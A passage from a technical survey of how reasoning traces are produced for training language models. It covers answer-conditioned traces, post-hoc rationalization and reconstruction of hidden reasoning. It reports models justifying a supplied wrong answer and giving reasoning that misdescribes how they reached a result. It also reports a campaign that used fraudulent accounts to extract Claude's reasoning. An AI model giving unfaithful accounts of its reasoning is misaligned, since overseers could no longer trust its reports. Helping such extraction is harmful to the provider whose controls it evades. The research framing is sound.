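On GSM8K, plain sampling and filtering did better than TRICE, so the more elaborate method is not clearly superior. Training on human-written traces reached only 58.6% on the same benchmark. Phan and colleagues suggest that much of this training goes toward matching how people phrase things. They did not formally assess the quality of the model's traces, and they noticed that it sometimes reached correct answers for the wrong reasons.

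Sampling and filtering is now the standard way to produce reasoning data for student models, and its main limit is still the questions that the sampled model never solves. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-32B failed all 64 attempts at about 13% of the 2025 AIME problems. They kept STaR's hint but gave it later. The model first attempts the problem without the hint. The program then finds the step in the first third of the trace where the model's uncertainty about its next words jumps most, goes back one step, and gives the hint there, keeping what the model had written before that point.

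They also filter the results. If a step is surprising but leaves the model almost certain of the answer, the trace may skip to an answer that was supplied in advance. The program scores every step for this pattern and discards the worst-scoring fifth of the traces. This filtering matters because students learn less from traces written with the answer in view than from filtered attempts made without it, as Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *CoTranslator*.

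### Letting the answer guide the search

Sampling from the question alone has two drawbacks, according to *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025). Few samples succeed on a hard question, and a correct trace can score badly because it words the answer differently from the reference. Variational methods instead draw traces from a second distribution, q, which can take the answer into account. They rely on the inequality

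log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)),

where E_q is an average over traces drawn from q. The first term is high when those traces make the correct answer likely. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far q departs from what the model would write given only the question. The two sides are equal when q is the true posterior. Raising the right-hand side therefore pushes q towards useful traces and teaches the model to write similar ones without the answer.

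The easiest way for q to make the answer likely is to state it. Phan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried a related method. In some runs the traces shrank to nothing, and in others the trace-writing model reasoned as usual, even incorrectly, and then appended the correct answer. In one of the latter runs, seeing the answer hardly changed the model's reasoning. Its divergence from the question-only model was 0.61 units over the reasoning and 42.5 over the final answer.

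*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this leakage by training the trace writer to imitate traces that came from the question alone and led to correct answers. The trace writer then produces eight new traces per question, and the program favours those that lead to correct answers and that the question-only model might plausibly have written. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks after this training, compared with 51.4% after ordinary training on the same data and 48.2% when the trace writer could not see the answer. But the training data included native traces from DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, so the experiment shows that a student can improve on reasoning it has already copied, which is easier than inventing it.

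*RAVR* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) needs no teacher traces. It uses one model with two prompts, one containing only the question and the other also containing the answer. With the second prompt, the model must write a first-person monologue without hinting that it was given the answer. A trace from this prompt earns a reward only if it makes the correct answer more likely than the model's question-only traces do on average. Training also makes the question-only traces more like the successful ones.

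A preliminary test gave Qwen3-1.7B the answers to 50 questions that it had failed eight times. For more than half, GPT-5 judged the resulting reasoning coherent and free of any sign that the model knew the answer. One question asked which renewable source runs closest to its full capacity. On its own, the model chose hydroelectric power, assuming that water always flows. When given the correct answer, geothermal, it reasoned that river flow varies and that geothermal plants can run continuously. The answer may have helped the model find a better argument, or the model may have just been justifying the answer it was given, and the text doesn't show which. A stricter test would give the model a wrong answer and check whether its reasoning looked just as coherent.

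Lin and colleagues also prove that seeing the answer makes the traces more useful on average. The proof assumes that the model's response to the second prompt is a sample from the true posterior, which prompting does not guarantee.

After training on general questions, RAVR scored 40.9% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 35.0% for GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. Across six benchmarks, its lead was smaller, at 44.8% to 43.5%. When Lin and colleagues removed the reward for answer-conditioned traces, the method did worse than GRPO. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model.

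### The thoughts behind ordinary text

Any passage of text can be y, with the passage before it as x, so none of this requires a question with a checkable answer. Quiet-STaR (Zelikman et al., 2024) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write short thoughts that help it predict ordinary text.

In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat human text as the compressed result of a longer thought process. A research paper, for example, gives the argument but not the calculations and background knowledge that its author relied on. Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write out the thoughts that might lie behind passages of mathematical web text. They then trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the text and the thoughts together. The thoughts came before the passage half the time, which teaches the model to use them, and after it the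 other half, which teaches the model to infer them.

| Training data | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| About 17 times as much original text | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Paraphrases with added reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| The original text with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |

GPT-4o-mini is a much stronger model, so some of the gain probably comes from its knowledge of mathematics. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, which helped less, so separating thoughts from text seems to matter too. When Ruan and colleagues made the trained model reason in ordinary text instead of the marked space for thoughts, its MATH score fell to 20.3%.

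They then tried to do without the stronger model after a short initial phase. In their method, BoLT, the model reads a passage and writes four candidate thoughts Z for the text X. The program gives each the weight

p(Z, X) / q(Z | X),

where p is the model's probability of writing the thought and then the text, and q is its probability of writing the thought after reading the text. The weight is high for simple thoughts that predict the passage well, and lower for thoughts that are obvious only in hindsight. The program picks one thought at random in proportion to these weights, and the next version of the model trains on the result. Performance improved over at least three rounds. The thoughts evidently help a model learn, but this is no evidence that the human authors had them, since other thoughts could predict the same passage equally well.

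REER (Reverse-Engineered Reasoning) applies a similar idea to writing tasks. In *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation*, Wang, Que and colleagues (2025) start with a good human-written response, such as a story, and search for a reasoning trace that gives it low perplexity, meaning that a model assigns high probability to each successive token. A model drafts a plan, then rewrites it one segment at a time with the finished story in view. At each step, the program keeps the version that gives the story the lowest perplexity. The researchers used the resulting 20,000 traces to train an 8-billion-parameter model.

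This score leaves out p(z | x), which the posterior includes, so it does not favour traces that a model would write from the request alone. A trace that contained the whole story would score best, and the method relies mainly on its instructions to prevent copying. The instructions also ask for phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait", so the second thoughts in these traces are partly stylistic and are weak evidence of how anyone would have planned the story.

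*R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) connects such second thoughts to actual changes in the draft. One model writes a draft, another criticises it, and the first turns the criticism into its own reflections and revises the draft. The method keeps only revisions that raise the draft's score. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting traces scored 80.7 on WritingBench, compared with 73.1 for what appears to be the REER model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces, because the two models also differed in their starting points and other training data.

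### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning on answer correctness is the most widely used of these approaches. The model writes several traces for each question, and a program gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes the traces with correct answers more likely. This maximises p(y | x) instead of its logarithm, so the gradient is the earlier one multiplied by p(y | x). Zhou and colleagues show that this training still pulls the model's traces towards the posterior, but more strongly on questions the model already answers well. GRPO also divides the rewards by their spread, which changes the strength of the pull again.

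| Current success rate on a question | Log-likelihood | Plain reinforcement learning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.90 | 3.00 |

These weights can decide between a shortcut and a derivation. In the worked example, the shortcut had a 95% chance on every question, so both objectives favoured it. Suppose instead that it always works on 95% of the questions and never on the rest, and that the model can't tell which are which. A derivation works 90% of the time on all of them. If the model writes a derivation with probability d, its average reward is

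0.9d + 0.95(1 − d),

which is highest when d is 0. Its average log-likelihood is

0.95 log(1 − 0.1d) + 0.05 log(0.9d),

which is highest when d is 0.5. The logarithm heavily penalises a model with no chance at all on some questions, so a few questions that defeat the shortcut are enough to keep the derivation alive.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026) brings reinforcement learning closer to maximizing the logarithm of the probability of success. Plain reinforcement learning adds up the gradients from the successful traces and divides by the number of samples. The paper's method, MaxRL, divides by the number of successes instead, so one success in 16 attempts counts as much as 16 successes would. The approximation improves as the number of samples grows, but the model still learns nothing from a question it never solves.

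Tajwar and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks. After GRPO training, the models were less likely than the untrained ones to find at least one correct answer in many attempts, a sign that their solutions had become less varied. MaxRL mostly avoided this. The researchers did not test for shortcuts, so MaxRL's advantage there remains a prediction from the formula. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes up the same objective and also notes that it gives more weight to questions on which success is rare.

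### When the answer depends on the trace

Training on answers can shape a trace only if the answer depends on it. If the model is equally likely to be correct whatever it writes, the posterior over traces is the same as the original distribution, and no kind of trace gains on any other. Lin and colleagues' proof puts a number on this. If s is the success rate after a given trace and μ is its average over all traces, one exact update raises the average success rate by

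Var(s) / μ,

where Var(s) is the variance of s. With the derivation and the guess, the gain is 18 percentage points. With the derivation and the shortcut, it is 0.04 points. If every trace has the same success rate, it is zero.

Written reasoning is most useful when the model can't easily answer without it. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) states that a latent trace helps when modeling the answer from the question alone is harder than modeling the trace from the question and then the answer from both. Phan and colleagues found that TRICE scored 55 points higher than training on direct answers on GSM8K, but only about two points higher on the BIG-Bench Hard tasks. Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that turning on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode raised its score from 20.9% to 67.3% on the 2025 AIME, but only from 71.2 to 71.8 on WritingBench. When a model reasons at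 length before writing an essay, the reasoning may therefore hardly affect the result.

Training can also make a useful trace redundant. The second term in the gradient, ∇ log p(y | x, z), makes the correct answer more likely after whatever trace the model wrote. If the model sees the same questions many times, it may memorise their answers and then answer correctly after any trace. In reinforcement learning, GRPO likewise gets no signal from a question when all its samples earn the same reward. Training then no longer favours the derivation over other traces, but it doesn't remove it either. The model may go on writing the derivation as a post-hoc rationalization, like Student C's.

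The trace is harder to bypass when the questions are too varied to memorise and the network can't reach the answer in a single pass, as in Ran-Milo and colleagues' path-following task. Even then, the reward reinforces whatever the network gets from the text, which may not be what a human reader would get.

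## What happens when reasoning is written backward from a known answer

Developers most need reasoning traces for hard questions, which a model seldom answers correctly on its own. If they show the model the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it, nearly every attempt reaches the correct answer. But a student model trained on these traces has to solve new questions without seeing the answer, so it may learn habits that only work when the answer is already known.

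### Filtering by the answer, and writing towards it

When the known answer is used only to filter traces, the model writes every trace from the question alone, as a student will have to. When the answer is in the prompt, as in STaR's retries, the model can become likely to write traces it would hardly ever write from the question alone.

Suppose a model is told that 89 is a factor of 8,633 and has to explain how to find it. It can write "Let's try 89", do one division and stop. The trace is short and correct, and it passes the filter. A student model that sees only 8,633 has no reason to start with 89, the last of the 24 primes it might have to try. Training on this trace teaches the student to name a factor it hasn't looked for, and on a new number it will probably name a wrong one.

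*Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mismatch between training and use. The teacher sees the answer when it writes the reasoning, but the student has to generate its reasoning from p(z | x), given only the question.

### One changed request

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from this mismatch by changing only the prompt. Qwen3-8B wrote reasoning traces for a set of maths problems under two prompts. One gave only the problem, and the other also gave the correct answer and asked for reasoning that arrives at it. A program kept only the traces that ended in the correct answer. The researchers used the 935 problems for which both prompts had produced such a trace, and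 trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of traces.

| Test | Trained on answer-blind traces | Trained on answer-conditioned traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and engineering) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 71.7% | 44.4% |

These are averages over three training runs. Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH500 before any of this training, so the answer-blind traces left its score unchanged and the answer-conditioned traces lowered it. The two students did equally well on the easiest problems but were about 20 points apart on the hardest.

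The answer-conditioned traces were shorter, but length does not explain the difference. Lee and colleagues cut each answer-blind trace to the length of its answer-conditioned counterpart and trained another student on the shortened traces, and that student scored 95.0%.

Part of the loss came from responses that never reached an answer. The student trained on answer-conditioned traces failed to answer 7.4% of the MATH500 problems within 32,768 tokens, compared with 0.4% for the other student. On problems that both students answered, it was still 9.5 points less accurate. It also wrote longer traces than the other student, although it had trained on shorter ones. Lee and colleagues suggest that it never learned to derive an unknown answer and so kept writing without converging on one.

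Without training on answer-blind traces for comparison, a developer could easily miss the damage in a weaker model, because answer-conditioned traces can still raise its score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 79.6% before training, 82.4% after training on its own answer-conditioned traces and 89.7% after training on answer-blind ones.

### The line that states the answer

Lee and colleagues call a trace answer-first if it states the correct answer within the first fifth of the reasoning. Of the answer-conditioned traces, 47.4% were answer-first, compared with 26.6% of the answer-blind ones. The answer-blind figure is probably so high partly because a short answer such as 2 can appear early in ordinary working.

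The habit seems to carry over to the student, but only weakly. On MATH500, with no answer in the prompt, the student trained on answer-conditioned traces stated its own final answer in the first fifth of the trace 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the other student. The gap was 9.4 points on problems that both students and the original model solved. But the student trained on answer-conditioned traces also wrote longer traces, so a fifth of a trace covered more text. When the researchers counted characters from the start instead, the gap shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

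The wording of the request matters far more than whether the model can see the answer. Lee and colleagues left the answer in the prompt but told the model to derive the solution from scratch and reveal the answer only at the end. The student's MATH500 score rose from 78.9% to 90.7%. With two more neutral instructions, it reached 93.7% and 94.3%. Seeing the answer therefore lowers the score by a point or two, and most of the drop comes from asking the model to argue towards it.

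The researchers also divided the answer-conditioned traces into 438 that were answer-first and 497 that were not. A student trained on the answer-first traces scored 64.2% on MATH500, and one trained on the rest scored 86.2%. Students trained on answer-blind traces for the same two groups of problems scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the choice of problems does not explain the gap.

They then deleted the line where the answer first appeared in each of the 438 answer-first traces, about 1.4% of the text. The student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, closing 83% of the gap with the matching answer-blind student. The 83% figure is approximate because the score before the deletion ranged from 64.2% to 71.8% over three training runs.

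Lee and colleagues interpret the answer-first traces as arguments built backward from the answer. But deleting the line that states the answer made the traces fairly good training data, which would not have happened if they argued backward throughout. Most of the harm therefore probably comes from that line, which trains the student to give an answer that nothing earlier in the text supports. Unless the student can work out the answer internally, it can only guess or recall it, and then write text that justifies it. The rest of the trace still lowered the score by about five points, so backward argument may explain some of the harm too.

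### How far the damage extends

STaR reveals the answer only for questions the model has failed. Lee and colleagues tested this approach by adding answer-conditioned traces for failed problems to a set of correct answer-blind traces. The added traces covered new and harder problems and all reached the correct answer, but they lowered both students' MATH500 scores. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 95.2% to 91.2% when the added traces made up 45.8% of the combined set, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's fell from 92.2% to 90.7% when they made up 27.6%.

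The damage also occurs when the teacher and student are unrelated models. Qwen3-8B trained on traces that a Nemotron model wrote after seeing the answer scored 14.8 points lower than students trained on traces the same teacher wrote without seeing it. With a GLM model as the teacher, the gap was 10.2 points. In programming, where the teacher saw a reference solution and the filter ran the problem's tests, the gap was a little over 9 points.

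Across eight models trained on their own traces, the drop in MATH500 score ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. The drop had a correlation of 0.96 with how much the model's answer-first rate rose when it could see the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose rate did not rise, had almost no drop in score. A developer can measure the rise in answer-first rate from a small sample of traces before training any student. However, eight models is a small number, and the researchers excluded a ninth, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise. They excluded it because both of its students nearly always failed to finish their answers, which made the comparison uninformative.

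Lee and colleagues found no clear harm from answer-conditioned traces on multiple-choice tests. Qwen3-8B scored 54.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, after training on answer-blind traces and 54.0% after training on answer-conditioned ones. On GPQA Diamond, the scores were 37.6% and 40.2%. The researchers conclude that the harm is limited to tasks that require a derivation. But both versions of the model had trained on maths traces, so the result shows only that the damage did not spread to multiple-choice questions. Training on answer-conditioned traces about such questions could have a different effect.

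### Measuring the answer's influence on a trace

Stating the answer early is only one sign that the answer shaped a trace. Peng and colleagues define measures of lexical, trajectory and probabilistic anchoring, and apply them mainly to open-ended requests, where the answer y is a whole response rather than a number.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that also appear in the trace:

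A_lex = Σ idf(w) min(n_z(w), n_y(w)) / Σ idf(w) n_y(w).

The sums run over the answer's content words, excluding words that appear in the question. Here n_z(w) and n_y(w) count how often the word w appears in the trace and in the answer, and idf(w) gives rare words more weight. A model can lower this score by choosing synonyms.

Trajectory anchoring measures how much the answer helps to predict the trace. At each position t, it compares the model's uncertainty about the next token with and without the answer, and then averages over the trace:

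A_traj = average over t of [H(next token | x, z₁…zₜ) − H(next token | x, y, z₁…zₜ)],

where H is entropy. If a model is equally unsure of the next token whether or not it sees the answer, that position adds nothing. If seeing the answer lowers the entropy from 1.2 to 0.9, it contributes 0.3. The score can be high even if the trace never mentions the answer.

Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much the trace helps to predict the answer:

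A_prob = [ℓ(y | x, z) − ℓ(y | x)] / (−ℓ(y | x)),

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the result is limited to between 0 and 1. If the answer costs 2 bits per token from the question alone and 1.5 bits after the trace, the score is 0.25. A high score is not always a bad sign, because a perfect derivation of a number would make that number almost certain. The measure therefore suits essays and advice better than maths.

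Peng and colleagues used four prompts to have Qwen3-4B-Thinking write reasoning traces for questions with known responses. They rescaled the scores from 0 to 100, using traces written without access to the answer to set the low end.

| Request | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that connects the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
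| The same, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to conceal the answer slightly reduced word overlap but increased trajectory anchoring by about a tenth. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more, because they keep checking for it. A model that must not reveal an answer may similarly have to keep track of it at every word.

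That explanation is speculative, since the entropies don't show that the network is monitoring anything. The effect is also fragile. On Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8, and to 50.4 with the threat. An earlier measure seemed to show the same increase, but most of it disappeared when the researchers recalibrated the scores against answer-blind traces.

Concealment can still produce better training data. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the instruction that raised the MATH500 score to 90.7% also told the model to hold back the answer until the end. If most of the harm in maths comes from one early line that states the answer, removing that line will help, even if the answer still influences the rest of the trace.

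### A wrong answer in the prompt

Showing a model a wrong answer is a more direct way to test whether it is deriving an answer or justifying one it was given. *One Student, Many Teachers* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to a training method in which the student writes the trace and a teacher supplies target probabilities for each token. The teacher is a copy of the same model with the correct answer added to its prompt.

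The researchers replaced the correct answer in the teacher's prompt with a randomly chosen wrong option and let the teacher write out its reasoning. The teacher ended with that wrong option on 59.1% of 44 science questions and 62.5% of 40 biology questions. Its ordinary errors would have matched that option about 13% or 14% of the time. A second teacher had no answer in its prompt, only a learned set of numbers placed before the question. It matched the same wrong option 15.9% and 12.5% of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

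This is good evidence that the visible answer often determined the conclusion, though the samples were small and all the questions were multiple choice. The teacher's deference to an answer that its prompt presented as correct may also have been reasonable. The test covered only the teacher, so it doesn't show that a student would inherit the tendency.

### Skeletons and translations

Peng and colleagues tried to weaken the answer's influence by having the model plan the reasoning before writing it. The model first writes a skeleton, a list of steps with labels such as "plan", "infer" and "backtrack" and short descriptions that leave out results, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". It then follows the skeleton to write the full trace. The model can see the answer at both stages, but the skeleton gives it something else to follow. In a second version, the researchers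 fine-tuned the teacher to write in this format more reliably.

They trained students on traces for 100,000 questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended requests, Qwen3-8B scored 50.8 after training on ordinary answer-conditioned traces, 56.3 with skeletons and 59.5 with the fine-tuned teacher. On the 2025 AIME, every version of the training lowered scores.

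| Training traces | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Ordinary answer-conditioned traces | 33.3% | 56.7% |
| Told to conceal the answer | 35.0% | 52.5% |
| Skeleton | 40.0% | 56.7% |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned teacher | 44.2% | 59.2% |

Even the best method left the smaller model about 26 points below where it started, and the larger one 14 points below. Peng and colleagues point out that the training questions contained little competition mathematics, so the visible answers may not be the main cause. The AIME comparison can't separate the effect of the visible answers from that of the question mix, because it includes no student trained on the same questions with traces written without seeing the answers.

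The skeleton method failed badly when Tang and colleagues tested it on maths problems in their work on CoTranslator, a different kind of repair that rewrites answer-conditioned traces to resemble answer-blind ones. For about 35,700 problems, they paired an answer-conditioned trace from DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a correct answer-blind trace from the same model. They trained a small model to turn the first trace into the second without seeing the question or the answer separately. They then used the small model to rewrite answer-conditioned traces for about 285,000 problems. The table shows the students' average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

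| Training traces | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind, filtered | 27.2% | 43.3% | 40.4% |
| Told to conceal the answer | 21.7% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| The same, with a threat | 19.5% | 30.8% | 28.2% |
| Skeleton | 7.7% | 12.4% | 9.9% |
| Rewritten by CoTranslator | 27.5% | 36.1% | 32.2% |

Rewriting closed the whole gap for the smallest of these students but little of it for the other two. Tang and colleagues report that CoTranslator keeps 95% of the accuracy of answer-blind traces with 36% of the compute, but the 95% applies only to their two 4-billion-parameter students. For the larger students, the figure was 80% to 86%.

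The rewriting helped most when the original traces were worst. Kimi-K3, a teacher model, tended to mention the answer early and refer to its instructions. Qwen3-4B-Base scored only 7.4% after training on Kimi-K3's original traces, but 26.2% after training on the rewritten ones. The translator had to be trained on the paired examples. In a smaller experiment, the student scored 17.6% with unrewritten traces, 23.4% when a trained translator rewrote them, and 7.4% when an untrained model did.

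Rewritten traces state the answer later and contain fewer signs of shortcuts, according to labels by GPT-6 Luna. But the rewriting model starts with a trace written from a known answer, so any search it adds only reconstructs how a search might have gone. A student may still learn useful habits from that text, even if no model carried out the search. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a correct final answer does not show that the reasoning caused it.

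### When a visible answer helps

Answer-conditioned traces don't always make poor training data. In a smaller comparison, Peng and colleagues trained students on answer-blind traces from a strong model, choosing the best of three attempts at each question. These students scored 46.7 on ArenaHard. Ordinary answer-conditioned traces led to a lower score, 44.0, but skeletons raised it to 48.2 and the fine-tuned teacher to 55.1. The answer-conditioned traces ended in reference responses that a model had improved over several rounds, which may explain part of the advantage of the last two methods. For open-ended requests, a better final response may help students more than a record of a real search.

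In two of the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the answer-conditioned teacher improved the student's score. It raised Phi-4-mini's maths score from 55.2% to 62.0%, slightly above the 61.4% reached with the teacher with the learned numbers. In this method, the student writes its own traces and never copies an early statement of the answer, which may be why the visible answer did no harm. Qwen3-1.7B-Base gained much less, rising from 16.4% to only 20.6%, while the other teacher took it to 51.0%.

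The other case is in the training data for the teacher with the learned numbers. The original biology examples had no real reasoning, so Ma and colleagues showed a larger model the correct answers and had it write some. The teacher's accuracy on biology questions rose from 32% to 58%. They did not compare this reasoning with reasoning written without the answers, but writing it from the answers evidently did not prevent a large gain on multiple-choice questions.

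Training can also change how a model uses a visible answer. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) give a 7-billion-parameter model both the question and the solution, and train it to write explanations that help a student learn. The training took only 125 steps on fewer than 17,000 maths and coding problems. Lee and colleagues' results come from models that were only prompted, so they don't rule out such a teacher. Zhou and colleagues' trained trace writer also produced better students when it could see the answer, but their method counteracts the mismatch by favouring traces that a model might plausibly have written without seeing the answer.

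In *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024) had Mistral-7B-Instruct explain the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained three small models on the explanations. They put the explanation before the answer in some training examples and after it in others. They also tried shuffling the words in the explanations. These are the results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options.

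| Training target | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Explanation, then answer | 67.2% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Answer, then explanation | 70.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Shuffled explanation, then answer | 34.6% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| Answer, then shuffled explanation | 69.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |

The student models did best when they gave the answer first, and it hardly mattered whether the explanation made sense. About 15 well-chosen words from each explanation helped as much as the whole text. Words that merely resembled the answer gave almost no benefit, so the explanations must have contained useful information connecting the question to the answer.

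These results fit with those of Lee and colleagues better than they first appear to. When the explanation follows the answer, the loss is

L = −log p(y | x) − log p(z | x, y).

The student learns to write the explanation after the answer, so it has the answer available when it explains, as the teacher did. On a new question, it can stop after the answer, so the explanation helps only by changing the network during training. In GPT-2, the correct answer usually became likely at an earlier layer after this training than after training on answers alone.

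How much a student loses by answering first also depends on the questions. A student that can choose between a few everyday options in a single pass loses little by committing early, unlike one that faces a competition problem. One explanation that Wadhwa and colleagues print begins by naming the correct option, so it would count as answer-first. Their students that answer first and explain afterwards are more accurate, but the explanations cannot have produced the answers.

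## Reconstructing the hidden reasoning of a proprietary model

A developer who trains on a proprietary model's responses does not have the model's own reasoning traces, but can have another model write a trace for each response. These reconstructed traces are answer-conditioned, meaning that the second model sees the response and works backward from it. They often make better training data than the responses alone. It is much less clear that they recover the proprietary model's reasoning, and nobody outside the company can check.

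Some companies have apparently tried to reconstruct a proprietary model's hidden reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these and DeepSeek for only about 150,000, but some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the internal reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

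This account comes only from Anthropic, which based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and similar evidence, and which cites the campaigns in support of export controls it already favoured. Anthropic doesn't report how useful the reconstructed reasoning was. Even when Claude wrote the original response, the reasoning it imagines afterwards is still a reconstruction. Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers by one method and then described a different one, carrying the one, and an account of longer reasoning could be wrong in the same way.

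### Learning to fill in the trace

Zhang and colleagues trained a model specifically for reconstruction, a method they call Trace Inversion. It relies on a surrogate, an open reasoning model whose traces anyone can read. The surrogate answers 10,000 public questions, which gives a trace t and a response y for each question x. Another model condenses each trace into a summary b that imitates the summaries of the closed teacher. The reconstruction model, which starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then learns to produce the trace from everything else, with the loss

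L = −log p(t | x, y, b).

After training, the trace-writing model receives the closed teacher's responses and summaries for 10,000 other questions and writes a reasoning trace for each. The student trains on these traces followed by the teacher's responses. Zhang and colleagues also trained a version of the trace-writing model that works without summaries.

Without summaries, the loss is lowest when the reconstruction model samples from the surrogate's posterior over traces, which doesn't depend on the closed teacher's probabilities. Even a perfect reconstruction model would therefore write traces that the surrogate might have written if it had produced the teacher's response. A summary adds some information about what the teacher did, though it can be as sparse and garbled as the one for the vector problem.

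GPT-5.4 mini, the closed teacher in these experiments, hides its reasoning, but OpenAI reports the reasoning's length in tokens. The model's summaries had a median length of 592 tokens, and the median trace was about 4.2 times as long as its summary, which suggests traces of very roughly 2,500 tokens. R1's traces averaged 6,131 tokens on questions from the same dataset, so a reconstruction model that learned from R1 may write far more than GPT-5.4 mini did.

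### Overlap with the native trace

To compare reconstructions with the real thing, Zhang and colleagues used R1 as the teacher and hid its traces from the reconstruction model. They scored the overlap in words with a measure called F1,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the reconstruction's tokens that also occur in the native trace and R is the share of the native trace's tokens that occur in the reconstruction. The realistic case uses a surrogate much weaker than the teacher, here a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (R1-Distill below).

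| Writer of the trace | F1 with summary | F1 without summary | Average tokens, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, prompted only | 35.4 | 37.6 | 979 and 1,040 |
| Qwen, trained on R1-Distill's traces | 52.8 | 49.0 | 4,972 and 5,434 |
| Qwen, trained on R1's traces | 64.4 | 57.1 | 5,767 and 6,021 |

Training clearly makes the text more like R1's. But two traces about the same problem will share the problem's numbers and notation, along with the usual phrases of a reasoning model, even if they follow different methods. The prompted model scored above 35 with traces about a sixth as long as R1's.

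F1 also ignores order. A native trace for 8,633 might test the 24 possible primes from the smallest up and succeed at 89. A model that was given the answer could write a reconstruction that starts with 89 and then runs through the other 23 in reverse. The two traces could have an F1 of 100, although only the native trace records a search for the factor. A measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order gives lower scores. With a summary, the model trained on R1-Distill's traces scores 24.8 and the prompted one scores 17.6. It would help to know how much two of R1's own traces for the same question overlap, since R1 would not write the same trace twice.

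One of the printed reconstructions shows how knowing the answer can affect a trace. A platoon has two soldiers left over when divided into groups of 7 or of 12, and the task is to find how many more soldiers would make both divisions exact. The reconstructed trace correctly derives 82. It then repeats the work and gives the next multiple of 84 as "84 + (84 -2)=82", although that sum is 166. Native traces contain errors too, but a model that already has the answer can write it after almost any expression.

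### Whose skill the student learns

Zhang and colleagues care more about the student's accuracy than about overlap. They point out that nobody can tell whether a reconstruction matches a closed model's true trace, and argue that this doesn't matter in practice if the student improves. The table shows their results with GPT-5.4 mini as the teacher. JEEBench is a set of physics, chemistry and mathematics problems.

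| Training data | Qwen, MATH500 | Qwen, JEEBench | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 42.1% | 16.6% |
| Teacher's final responses | 68.4% | 27.6% | 13.0% | 6.3% |
| Teacher's summaries and responses | 19.8% | 1.6% | 16.4% | 5.5% |
| Reconstructions, R1 as surrogate | 76.0% | 43.7% | 52.4% | 19.9% |
| R1's own traces and responses | 72.2% | 43.7% | 59.6% | 23.8% |
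| Reconstructions, R1-Distill as surrogate | 73.2% | 31.6% | 48.3% | 16.8% |
| R1-Distill's own traces and responses | 63.2% | 19.7% | 48.8% | 11.3% |

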